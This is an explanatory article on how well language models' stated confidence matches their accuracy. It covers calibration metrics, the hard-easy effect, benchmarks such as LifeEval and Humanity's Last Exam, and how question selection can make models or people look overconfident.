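# Language model calibration on questions too hard for people to check

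## What does it mean for a language model to be calibrated?

People ask language models, the text-writing programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, questions about medicine, law, code and mathematics. Some of the answers are wrong, and the wrong ones usually read as fluently as the right ones. One remedy is to attach a confidence to each answer, which is the probability that the answer is correct. A model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often its answers are correct. For example, 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence should be correct.

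The idea is familiar from weather forecasting, where it ought to rain on seven in ten of the days that had a 70% chance of rain. For language models, Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, write the condition as

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid h(Q,A) = p] = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Here $h(Q,A)$ is the model's confidence in answer $A$ to question $Q$, and $Y$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The condition is about averages, so one wrong answer given with 80% confidence doesn't show that the model is miscalibrated. A calibrated model gets about one in five such answers wrong. Testing calibration requires collecting many answers, having a grader (a person, an answer key or a program) label each one correct or incorrect, and comparing the fraction correct at each confidence level with the stated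 confidence.

Most benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, can already be used to measure calibration, but developers mostly don't do this. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures. They offer this as an illustration, not a full survey.

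### Four ways to get a confidence score

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for a number. This works with any model, and stated confidence is the kind that users see. The numbers tend to be coarse. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that, on one test, chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did so in 61%.

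How a model is asked for its confidence also matters. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels running from certain to no idea, and a choice to answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, minus 2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. The number and the label barely correlated (0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement). Under the points scheme, answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model that is 90% confident should always answer. But when the models stated 90% or more, they passed 27% of the time. Larger models may be more consistent than these, which have at most 7 billion parameters.

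A second measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the probability of the whole answer. For example, an answer made of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36.

On a multiple-choice question, the answer is a single letter, and the probability the model gives that letter can serve as its confidence. Free text is harder because the same answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", which have different probabilities. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) solved this by turning every answer into a true-or-false question. The model proposes an answer, and the researchers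 paste it into a new prompt that asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false. The probability of "(A)" is the model's confidence, which they call P(True). Token probabilities become unreliable when the model reasons in writing first. Michael and colleagues noticed that a line such as "therefore the answer should be C" strongly biases the probability of the letter C that follows.

Models choose tokens partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same question. Repeated sampling uses this variation to estimate confidence. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) put each question to the model many times and use a second model to reduce each response to a short standard answer. They then group the answers that mean the same thing and take the largest group's share as the confidence. If seven responses in ten reduce to "Paris", the confidence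 is 70%. This method directly measures how consistent the answers are, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets 100%.

The last method is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Researchers run the model on questions whose answers they can label, record the activations, and train the classifier to predict whether the model's answer is right. Kadavath and colleagues used a similar method. They drew 30 answers to each of a large set of trivia questions, labelled them, and trained the model with an extra output to predict how often it would be right, a score they call P(IK), for "I know". *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on three open models and found that a simple probe took less compute to run than generating a single token and was generally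 the best method for two of the models. Stated confidence did best for the third. Unlike the other methods, a probe cannot produce any number until somebody has supplied labelled answers to train it.

The choice also depends on how much access one has to the model. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 variants, of which 11 need only the model's text and the other 16 need token probabilities or activations.

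The score can also refer to different things. P(True) is the probability that one particular answer is correct, while P(IK) is how often the model would get the question right over many attempts. If a model solves a problem in 60 attempts out of 100, the right figure for the question is 60%, even though each answer is either right or wrong. Yang and colleagues show that the two targets differ in practice, so published calibration figures are comparable only if they use the same one.

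### Measuring calibration

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins by confidence and, in each bin, compares the average confidence with the share of answers that are correct:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|.$$

$N$ is the number of answers, $n_b$ the number in bin $b$, $\text{acc}(b)$ the share of them that are correct and $\text{conf}(b)$ their average confidence. Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging, which gives large gaps more weight:

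$$\text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr)^2}.$$

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of expert-level academic questions, measures calibration from the confidence that models state. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) does the same for 398 research-level proof problems in theoretical computer science.

Both measures depend on the choice of bins. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. Michael and colleagues use ten of equal width and an eleventh for answers with exactly 100% confidence. The choice can matter a good deal. For one of the scores that Ghosh and colleagues computed, ECE fell from 0.050 to 0.034 on the same 842 questions when they went from 15 bins to 10. Neither measure shows the direction of the error, so researchers commonly also report overconfidence, which is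 average confidence minus accuracy when the result is positive.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the label $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a model that gives 50% confidence to every answer scores 0.25. On average, the score is lowest when each confidence equals the true probability that the answer is correct.

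### Calibration and discrimination

A model can be perfectly calibrated on a set of questions even if its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to distrust. For example, a model might correctly answer 95% of 80 easy questions and 35% of 20 hard ones, which makes 76 + 7 = 83 right answers out of 100. If it gives 83% confidence every time, all the answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 83%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero.

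Separating correct answers from wrong ones is a different property, discrimination. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet. Draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random, and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins: 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Here are three ways of assigning confidence to the same 100 answers:

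| Confidence | ECE | RMS calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83% on every question | 0 | 0 | 0.141 | 0.50 |
| 95% on easy, 35% on hard | 0 | 0 | 0.084 | 0.84 |
| 47.5% on easy, 17.5% on hard | 0.415 | 0.432 | 0.270 | 0.84 |

Replacing the flat 83% with separate figures for easy and hard questions keeps ECE at zero and raises AUROC from 0.50 to 0.84. Halving those figures makes the calibration much worse, but AUROC does not change because it depends only on the order of the scores.

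The Brier score depends on both properties. It equals calibration error, minus resolution (how far accuracy in the different bins departs from overall accuracy), plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. In the example, that last term is 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.1411. The flat 83% has no calibration error and no resolution, so its score is 0.1411. Using separate figures gives a resolution of 0.0576, which lowers the score to 0.0835.

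Real models show the same split. Ghosh and colleagues tested models on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, and measured an ECE of 0.037 for stated confidence and 0.070 for repeated sampling. But stated confidence, once recalibrated, had a low ECE because it stayed near 28% most of the time. Repeated sampling was the more useful signal despite its higher ECE, with twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).

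How much discrimination a model needs depends on what it is used for. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) puts the usual AUROC on realistic factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85. The paper simulates a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To bring errors down to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

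Calibration also differs from accuracy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) illustrates this with a model that always gives 0% confidence. Its calibration error is zero if it is always wrong and 100% if it is always right.

### The set of questions is part of the claim

The flat 83% is miscalibrated within each group of questions. The model is 12 points underconfident on the easy questions, where it is right 95% of the time, and 48 points overconfident on the hard ones, where it is right 35% of the time. These errors cancel overall because there are four times as many easy questions as hard ones. If the mix were reversed, with 20 easy questions and 80 hard ones, the same model would get 47 right, and its 83% confidence would be 36 points too high overall.

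So a claim that a model is calibrated has to specify the questions. The invented numbers follow a pattern that is often found in real ones, since Michael and colleagues found a hard-easy effect in language models. But difficulty is only one way to divide a set of questions. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that answers questions about US state capitals and also supplies citations for theorems in functional analysis. It could be underconfident about the capitals, overconfident about the citations, and perfectly calibrated over the two together. The paper's remedy is multicalibration, which means calibration within many overlapping groups of questions at once. The method adjusts the confidence scores, group by group, until the gaps between confidence and accuracy are small.

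The adjustment needs labelled answers from every group it is meant to cover. It also cannot be made for a single question, because a real case normally has only one outcome, which does not reveal the probability. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares confidence with the true probability case by case, which is possible only because it uses invented cases, including invented rules that produce the outcomes.

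### Questions with labels and questions without

Most published calibration results come from questions whose answers are easy to check. A program can check a trivia answer by comparing strings, a multiple-choice answer by using an answer key, and code by running tests.

A specialist can check the answers to other questions, including research-level proofs, but only with time and effort, and specialists make mistakes. Experts wrote and reviewed the questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*, but *HLE-Verified* (2026) still had to recheck and revise the exam.

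Some questions are past the verification limit, which means that people, with the tools they have, cannot reliably tell whether an answer is right. Examples include whether an informal argument is sound when it is too long and strange for any specialist to follow, and what a policy will do over the next fifty years. The limit can move, because a proof-checking program can make a proof checkable if someone has stated the theorem correctly in the program's language, and a forecast becomes checkable when its date arrives.

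People can label answers as correct or incorrect only for questions they can check, whether easily or with a lot of effort. On harder questions, a model is still either calibrated or not, but nobody can measure which, because ECE, RMS calibration error and the Brier score are all calculated from those labels.

Confidence also matters most past the verification limit, because the user has no other test of the answer. Within that limit, a programmer who doubts a piece of code can run it, and a patient who doubts a diagnosis can see a doctor. Yona and colleagues expect verification to become a bigger problem as outputs become more sophisticated and harder for users to check, so they call honest communication of uncertainty a safety requirement. Kadavath and colleagues were already worried in 2022 about how AI systems would behave when they "have some knowledge or insight that humans lack".

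Relying on a model's confidence score on questions people can't check means assuming that confidence and accuracy are related in the same way as on labeled questions, which is true only under certain conditions. Suppose that in the example people can check the 80 easy questions but none of the 20 hard ones. A tester would see 95% accuracy, adjust the model's confidence to 95%, and correctly report that the model is perfectly calibrated on the questions people can check. The model would be 60 points overconfident on the other 20.

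## How does calibration change as checkable questions get harder?

As questions get harder, models usually lower their confidence, but by less than their accuracy falls. This produces the hard-easy effect, in which models are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The size of the effect varies a lot between models, and averaging over a whole test can hide it.

Properly measuring how difficulty affects calibration requires questions that differ in little besides difficulty, which most tests don't have. A logic puzzle and a trivia question differ in many ways, so if a model is more overconfident on the puzzle, difficulty is only one possible reason.

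### LifeEval

Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping everything else the same. Each question gives an American's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A smaller margin makes the question harder.

Nobody needs to know when any particular person died. The US Social Security Administration publishes life tables, which give the probability of dying at each age, and these determine the chance that a guess is right. If the model guesses age $k$ with radius $r$, for a person of sex $s$ who has reached age $a$, that chance is

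$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s),$$

where $S_i(a,s)$ is the probability that the person lives to age $i$ and $q_i(s)$ is the probability of dying at that age after reaching it. So LifeEval can compare a model's confidence with the true probability, and not just with a right or wrong answer.

The researchers put 808 of these questions to 11 models. With a radius of one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a radius of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. So the chance of being right rose by 82 points from the hardest questions to the easiest, while confidence rose by 46.

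The guesses themselves were good. The best possible guesses would be right 56.8% of the time on average, and ten of the 11 models scored between 53.0% and 54.5%. What separated the models was how well they judged their chances. Michael and colleagues measure this with a hard-easy coefficient. They define a question's difficulty $d$ as 1 minus the best achievable probability, and the coefficient is the slope when they regress overconfidence on $d$. Because the guesses were nearly optimal, the chance of being right was about $1-d$, so for a model with confidence $c(d)$

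$$\text{overconfidence} \approx c(d) - (1-d).$$

The coefficient is the number of points by which overconfidence grows for each point that achievable accuracy drops. It is 0 if the model's confidence falls as fast as its chance of being right, and 1 if its confidence never changes. The average was 0.168 for the five reasoning models and 0.732 for the six chat models, so when achievable accuracy drops by 10 points, the reasoning models lower their confidence by about 8 points and the chat models by less than 3.

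| Model | Type | Score (%) | Average confidence (%) | Hard-easy coefficient | Answers that clearly used the life tables (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4 | 57.2 | 0.053 | 71.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8 | 53.4 | 0.092 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 54.5 | 53.1 | 0.180 | 0.1 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.2 | 54.1 | 0.189 | 50.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0 | 49.8 | 0.327 | 0.3 |
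| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 53.8 | 63.6 | 0.192 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5 | 59.8 | 0.604 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 53.3 | 63.7 | 0.782 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 53.5 | 72.0 | 0.874 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 48.4 | 59.9 | 0.941 | 9.9 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0 | 79.8 | 0.996 | 0.0 |

A model's average overconfidence can hide how its calibration changes with difficulty. GPT-4o was only 5 points overconfident overall, but its coefficient of 0.604 means that its confidence was well above its accuracy on hard questions and below it on easy ones.

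The last column matters because the life tables are public, and a model that has memorized them can use them to get the right confidence. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each answer used specific figures from the tables, and it found that at least half of the answers from three of the reasoning models did. Among answers that showed no sign of using the tables, the average coefficients barely changed (0.197 and 0.728), although only 36 of o3's answers were left. The two Claude Sonnet models are better evidence, since they almost never used the tables and still had much lower coefficients than most chat models.

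Michael and colleagues explain the hard-easy effect the way psychologists have explained it in people. Confidence is a noisy signal of the chance of being right, so it changes less than that chance does.

LifeEval probably shows models near their best calibration, because each question states the margin of error that makes it easy or hard. Guessing to within a year is obviously harder than guessing to within 20 years, whereas a hard physics problem can look just like an easy one.

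The same study also used five ordinary question sets, on which difficulty is less visible. One consists of 86 logic puzzles from the US law school admission test. Seven models solved between 29% and 45% of them and were overconfident by 26 to 55 points. The other four solved at least 95%. Three of these had average confidence within 5 points of their accuracy, and o3 was 15 points underconfident. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 89% confidence and got 34% right, while o3 averaged 82% confidence and got 97% right. All the models answered the same puzzles, so calibration depends on how hard a question is for the particular model.

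### How models compare with people

People also show a hard-easy effect, and there is some evidence that models adjust to difficulty even less than people do. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B on multiple-choice questions in three sciences at high school, college and expert level. These are GPT-4o's results when it answered and stated its confidence together, with ECE in percentage points:

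| Subject | High school: accuracy / ECE | College: accuracy / ECE | Expert: accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 72.0 / 20.6 | 67.0 / 25.3 | 43.3 / 43.4 |
| Chemistry | 79.0 / 12.5 | 59.0 / 31.1 | 35.0 / 48.5 |
| Biology | 94.8 / 2.9 | 95.7 / 4.0 | 68.6 / 20.1 |

Calibration error follows accuracy more closely than it follows educational level. College biology was no harder for GPT-4o than high school biology, and its ECE was almost the same on both. The table also allows a rough estimate of average confidence, which equals accuracy plus ECE if all of the error is overconfidence. In physics, this estimate is about 93%, 92% and 87% at the three levels, so it falls 6 points while accuracy falls 29.

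Xu and colleagues compare the models' slopes with results that the psychologists Don Moore and Paul Healy published in 2008, and find the human slope steeper. The comparison is loose because the original questions were not available, so the people and the models answered different ones.

The paper also tested a method in which the model read ten questions and predicted how many it could answer correctly, without answering any. GPT-4o's ECE fell from 48.5 to 16.1 points on expert chemistry and from 43.4 to 21.1 on expert physics. But Llama 3's ECE on college biology, where it had been well calibrated, rose from 1.4 to 17.1. For Llama 3 and Claude 3, the method mostly lowered confidence regardless of difficulty, which improves calibration on hard questions but worsens it on easy ones. Only GPT-4o's confidence became clearly more sensitive to difficulty.

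A trivia tournament gives a more direct comparison, since people and models faced the same questions. For *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) hired expert writers to produce 243 questions, each a series of clues that starts obscure and gets easier. One question begins with a clue about an artist who cloned part of a man's body from a relative's genetic samples, and ends by asking which portraits a Dutch artist with a bandaged ear painted of himself. Teams can interrupt, or "buzz", at any point to answer. A correct answer earns points and a wrong one loses them, so a team should buzz once it is confident enough. On this question, GPT-4o buzzed early with "Rodin statues", while the human team waited and correctly answered "Van Gogh self-portraits".

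Seventeen teams of experienced players and three models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and the much smaller Mistral 7B) played 93 matches. All three models were overconfident early in the questions, when the clues were hardest. GPT-4 and GPT-4o buzzed with wrong answers much more often than the human teams. Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain this, because the better models' guesses were more accurate than those of the bottom three quarters of human players for most of each question.

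In a separate exercise, 15 players wrote down a guess after every clue and said whether they would buzz. On most questions, players would buzz on more than half of their right guesses, while the models stayed below 45%. With more clues, people became more likely to buzz on a right answer and the models became less likely to, so the models were also underconfident when they were right.

The rules may have made the models look somewhat worse. Sung and colleagues used data from ordinary trivia questions to set the confidence threshold at which each model buzzed, then applied it to questions that writers had deliberately made hard for AI. If a model's confidence drops too little on harder questions, a threshold that works on easy ones will let it buzz with too many wrong answers. Human players can become more cautious after losing points, but the models' thresholds were fixed.

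### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* has 2,500 questions and is much harder than these tests. Its scores now cover almost two years of models. When the exam came out in early 2025, Phan and colleagues reported accuracies below 10% and RMS calibration errors above 80 points. These results are partly due to mistakes in the answer key and to the way the questions were chosen, since a question was included only if several leading models got it wrong. In August 2025, 28 of the 33 models on the exam's leaderboard still had calibration errors of 70 points or more.

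Calibration errors have since fallen. In early December 2026, the most accurate model on the leaderboard got 54.8% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 39. Among the ten other models with accuracy above 30% and a published calibration error, that error ranged from 20 to 57. The table gives the leaderboard's figures for some well-known models in 2025 and in February 2026.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error | Accuracy + error |
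|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 21.6 | 72 | 94 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3 | 50 | 75 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 96 |

The last column roughly estimates each model's average stated confidence by adding its accuracy to its calibration error. The sum is exact if a model always states the same confidence and that confidence is too high, because its calibration error is then its confidence minus its accuracy. Real models vary their confidence, which can make the sum too high. However, *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the data company Scale AI, reports both the average confidence and the calibration error of four models on the exam, and for each model the sum was within 3 points of the average confidence.

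Calibration errors seem to have fallen mostly because models get more questions right while stating much the same confidence. On the December 2026 leaderboard, the 22 models with accuracy below 10% have a median error of 81, while the 11 models above 30% that have a published error have a median of 47. The second group's median error is 34 points lower, and its median accuracy is 34 points higher, at 41% compared with 7%. The median estimate of average confidence differs little, at about 88% in the first group and 83% in the second.

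One exception is a pair of models on the leaderboard with almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but calibration errors of 20 and 51. By the same estimate, the first states about 67% confidence on average and the second about 97%, so the first model's lower calibration error comes from its lower confidence.

### Does lower confidence mean better self-knowledge?

A model can reduce its calibration error on a hard exam by lowering its confidence in every answer, even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones any better. This may account for some of the improvement in OpenAI's o3, which scored 20.3% on *Humanity's Last Exam* in April 2025 with a calibration error of 34, compared with 83 for its predecessor, o1.

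As a baseline, Han and colleagues kept o3's answers but replaced its confidence scores with random numbers between 0 and 100. The random scores had an error of 36, and o3's own scores were not significantly better. The other three models' confidence scores were far worse than random. For o1, random scores would have cut the error from 83 to 45.

Random numbers do this well because they average 50%, which is closer to a low accuracy than o1's average confidence of 93%. o3's confidence scores were also spread almost evenly between 0 and 100, and its accuracy was not clearly higher when its confidence was higher.

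The same baseline can be worked out for newer models. If confidence is random and a model's accuracy is $a$, the RMS calibration error is about

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12} + (0.5 - a)^2}.$$

This baseline is four to six points higher than the values Han and colleagues found for their four models, so it is a lenient standard. GPT-5 Pro had an error of 49 against a baseline of 34, Claude Opus 4.6 had 46 against 33, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 50 against 29. Of the 11 most accurate models with published errors in December 2026, only one, with an error of 20, beats the baseline.

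A model's confidence can be informative even if it scores worse than random numbers, because a badly calibrated model can still tend to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The leaderboard doesn't report AUROC, which measures this tendency, so it doesn't show whether any of these models has it.

Han and colleagues also tested the four models on GSM8K, a set of simple arithmetic word problems. If o3 had learned to judge its answers, it should have been very confident on these problems, but it averaged 84% confidence while getting 96.7% right. Its calibration error was 24, compared with 3 or 4 for the other three models.

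| Model | Arithmetic: accuracy / confidence (%) | Humanity's Last Exam: accuracy / confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96.7 / 84 | 20.3 / 55 |
| o4-mini | 96.9 / 99 | 18.1 / 77 |
| o3-mini | 96.2 / 100 | 13.4 / 96 |
| o1 | 96.4 / 100 | 8.0 / 93 |

Some of o3's caution came from the wording of the prompt. When the researchers asked it to explain its confidence as well as its answer, it didn't supply the explanation, but its average confidence on the arithmetic rose to 90% and its error fell to 9.

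But o3 was more cautious on the harder questions. Its confidence was 29 points lower on the exam than on the arithmetic, while o1's was only 7 points lower. So o3 could tell the two sets of questions apart to some extent, although its accuracy fell much further, by 76 points. This is equivalent to a hard-easy coefficient of about 0.6, compared with 0.19 on LifeEval. The tests are very different, but the two figures fit the idea that o3 adjusts its confidence better when the difficulty is clear from the question.

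Smaller models give a clearer case of accuracy rising towards a fixed level of confidence. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on school science questions and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% on both sets. Larger models were better calibrated because they got more questions right. In the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy on the science questions rose from 33.7% for the smallest model to 91.8% for the largest, and ECE fell from 50 points to 2.

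Discrimination improved much less. The smallest Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.52 on the science questions and the largest had 0.66. Gemma 3 12B got 89.2% of them right and had a respectable ECE of 7 points, but its AUROC was 0.51, so its confidence was almost useless for finding its mistakes.

It is less certain whether this also describes frontier models. The exam's leaderboard shows a similar pattern, but the confidence there is only an estimate. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models on five sets of questions and also found that calibration error fell as accuracy rose. The correlation was exactly -1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, as a fixed, high level of confidence would produce, and close to -1 for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. It was -0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which stayed fairly well calibrated even where its accuracy was low. With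 five points per model, the correlations are only a rough guide.

One reason for the high confidence is the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models on multiple-choice questions before and after this training. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on average and ECE by 13.1. Formatting the questions as a chat added another 2.7 points to ECE. The trained models' confidence in an answer was also 16 to 27 points higher when it appeared as their own than when it appeared in the user's message, depending on how the researchers asked.

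*Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) is the main evidence on the other side. It tested 20 models on 4,515 questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, using three styles of prompt, and collected 270,900 answers. With each answer, the models gave their confidence and rated the question's difficulty, both from 0 to 10. The paper calls the models well calibrated. Their accuracy was above 90% where they were most confident and fell steadily as their confidence fell, and they were less confident about questions they rated as harder.

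This shows that the confidence scores carry information, which a fixed level of confidence would not. It is weaker evidence about hard questions, because the models got 81% right overall and averaged 61% even on the hardest of the five exams. The calibration results also pool all the exams, so they could hide overconfidence on the hardest one. And since the exams are public and some date back to 1981, the models may have seen many of the answers in training.

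### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning models did much better than chat models on LifeEval, which suggests that thinking for longer improves a model's confidence estimates as well as its answers. Mei and colleagues tested this by running o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each at low, medium and high levels of reasoning.

The effect depended on whether the extra reasoning led to more correct answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% between the lowest and highest levels of reasoning, and ECE fell by 5.5%. On StrategyQA, where accuracy was already fairly high, neither changed much. On SimpleQA, which asks for short and often obscure facts, accuracy rose only a little and ECE rose by much more.

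The researchers then looked at the questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the model's average confidence in its wrong answers. Going from low to high reasoning raised that confidence by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

These results are compatible with LifeEval, where a model can work out by reasoning how widely ages at death vary, and so how likely its guess is to be right. But further reasoning can't supply an obscure fact the model doesn't know, and may only produce more arguments for the answer it already has. That would be a serious problem on hard questions, where models tend to reason longest.

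Having a model look for mistakes in its reasoning can work better. Mei and colleagues gave the first round of reasoning to a fresh copy of the model, asked it to find flaws, and had it state a new confidence in the original answer. This improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially on SimpleQA. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been the best calibrated, became more overconfident.

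### The newest models

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and results for newer models often leave out calibration. The December 2026 leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Claude Sonnet 5.5's accuracy, 46.1%, but not its calibration error. Scale Labs also lists scores for HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of the exam released in September 2026, but its overview gives only accuracy for the top three models, which get between 53% and 61% right. At those accuracies, a model that still stated 90% confidence on average would be about 30 to 37 points overconfident.

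## How much of the overconfidence comes from how hard questions are selected?

Part of the overconfidence models show on hard tests comes from how people choose the questions. If a test keeps only questions that other models got wrong, even a calibrated model can look overconfident, and mistakes in the answer key make it look more so. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, correcting faulty questions and answers removes between an eighth and a fifth of the calibration error. The effect of question selection is harder to estimate, but it doesn't explain why models with the same accuracy on the same questions can have very different calibration errors.

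Psychologists had a similar argument about people. In 1977 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people answering two-option general knowledge questions were overconfident on sets where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. Many researchers attributed the overconfidence to a bias, such as remembering mainly the evidence that supports one's answer. Others showed that a judge with no bias can produce the same pattern.

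### Regression to the mean

Suppose half the questions in a set are easy, so that the judge has a 90% chance of answering correctly, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The judge can't be sure which are which, but has a hunch that is right three times out of four. Of the questions that seem easy, three quarters really are, so the judge gets 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80% of them right. By the same sum, the judge gets 60% of the questions that seem hard. Stating 80% and 60% is therefore perfect calibration, but it doesn't look that way once someone sorts the questions by their real difficulty:

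| Questions | Average confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seem easy | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Seem hard | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Are easy | 75 | 90 | -15 |
| Are hard | 65 | 50 | +15 |

This is regression to the mean, which happens because confidence is a noisy signal of the chance of being right. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) shows that random error in people's judgments can produce two findings that seemed to contradict each other. Studies that sorted judgments by objective probability found underconfidence, while calibration studies, which sort them by stated confidence, mostly found overconfidence.

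Under the statistical explanation, the judge isn't biased, but people who rely on the judge's stated confidence can still be misled. Someone who asks only hard questions will get answers with an average stated confidence of 65%, and half of those answers will be wrong.

*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) describes two further sources of a spurious hard-easy effect. One is that researchers use accuracy both to measure how hard the questions are and to calculate overconfidence, which is confidence minus accuracy. Suppose someone's true accuracy and confidence are both 75% on every set of questions. If they happen to get 70% right on one set, it will look harder than average and they will look 5 points overconfident. If they happen to get 80% right on another, it will look easier than average and they will look 5 points underconfident.

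Question selection matters little for most of the language model results, because the tests are large and the gaps between confidence and accuracy are wide. Even on the 86 law school puzzles, chance typically moves a model's accuracy by only about 5 points, while the weaker models were overconfident by 26 to 55 points.

The other source is that confidence can't go below 0% or above 100%, so random errors near either end mostly push it toward the middle. If the right confidence is 5%, an error can raise it by up to 95 points but lower it by at most 5, so noise alone looks like overconfidence. But symmetric noise can't push the average past 50%, and o1's average confidence of 93% on *Humanity's Last Exam* is far higher than this noise could produce.

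Juslin and colleagues corrected 17 of their own data sets for both problems. Before the corrections, overconfidence grew by 0.63 points for each point that accuracy dropped. Correcting only for the ends of the scale reduced this to 0.41, and correcting only for the double use of accuracy reduced it to 0.42. Correcting for both reduced it to 0.20, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. They advise caution about the last figure, since each correction depends on assumptions and the errors may add up.

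### Trick questions and random samples

Rome is farther north than New York, but many people asked which is farther north will choose New York because its winters are colder. Colder places usually are farther north, but this pair is an exception. People who write quizzes like surprising facts, so their questions probably include more of these exceptions than a random sample would.

To test whether question selection makes people look overconfident, psychologists compared ordinary quiz questions with randomly sampled ones, such as questions about pairs drawn from a list of all German cities above a certain size. Juslin and colleagues collected the results of 95 studies that used quiz questions and 35 that used random samples. Average confidence was 73% in both groups. Accuracy was 64% on the quiz questions, which is 9 points of overconfidence, and 72% on the random samples, which is 1 point.

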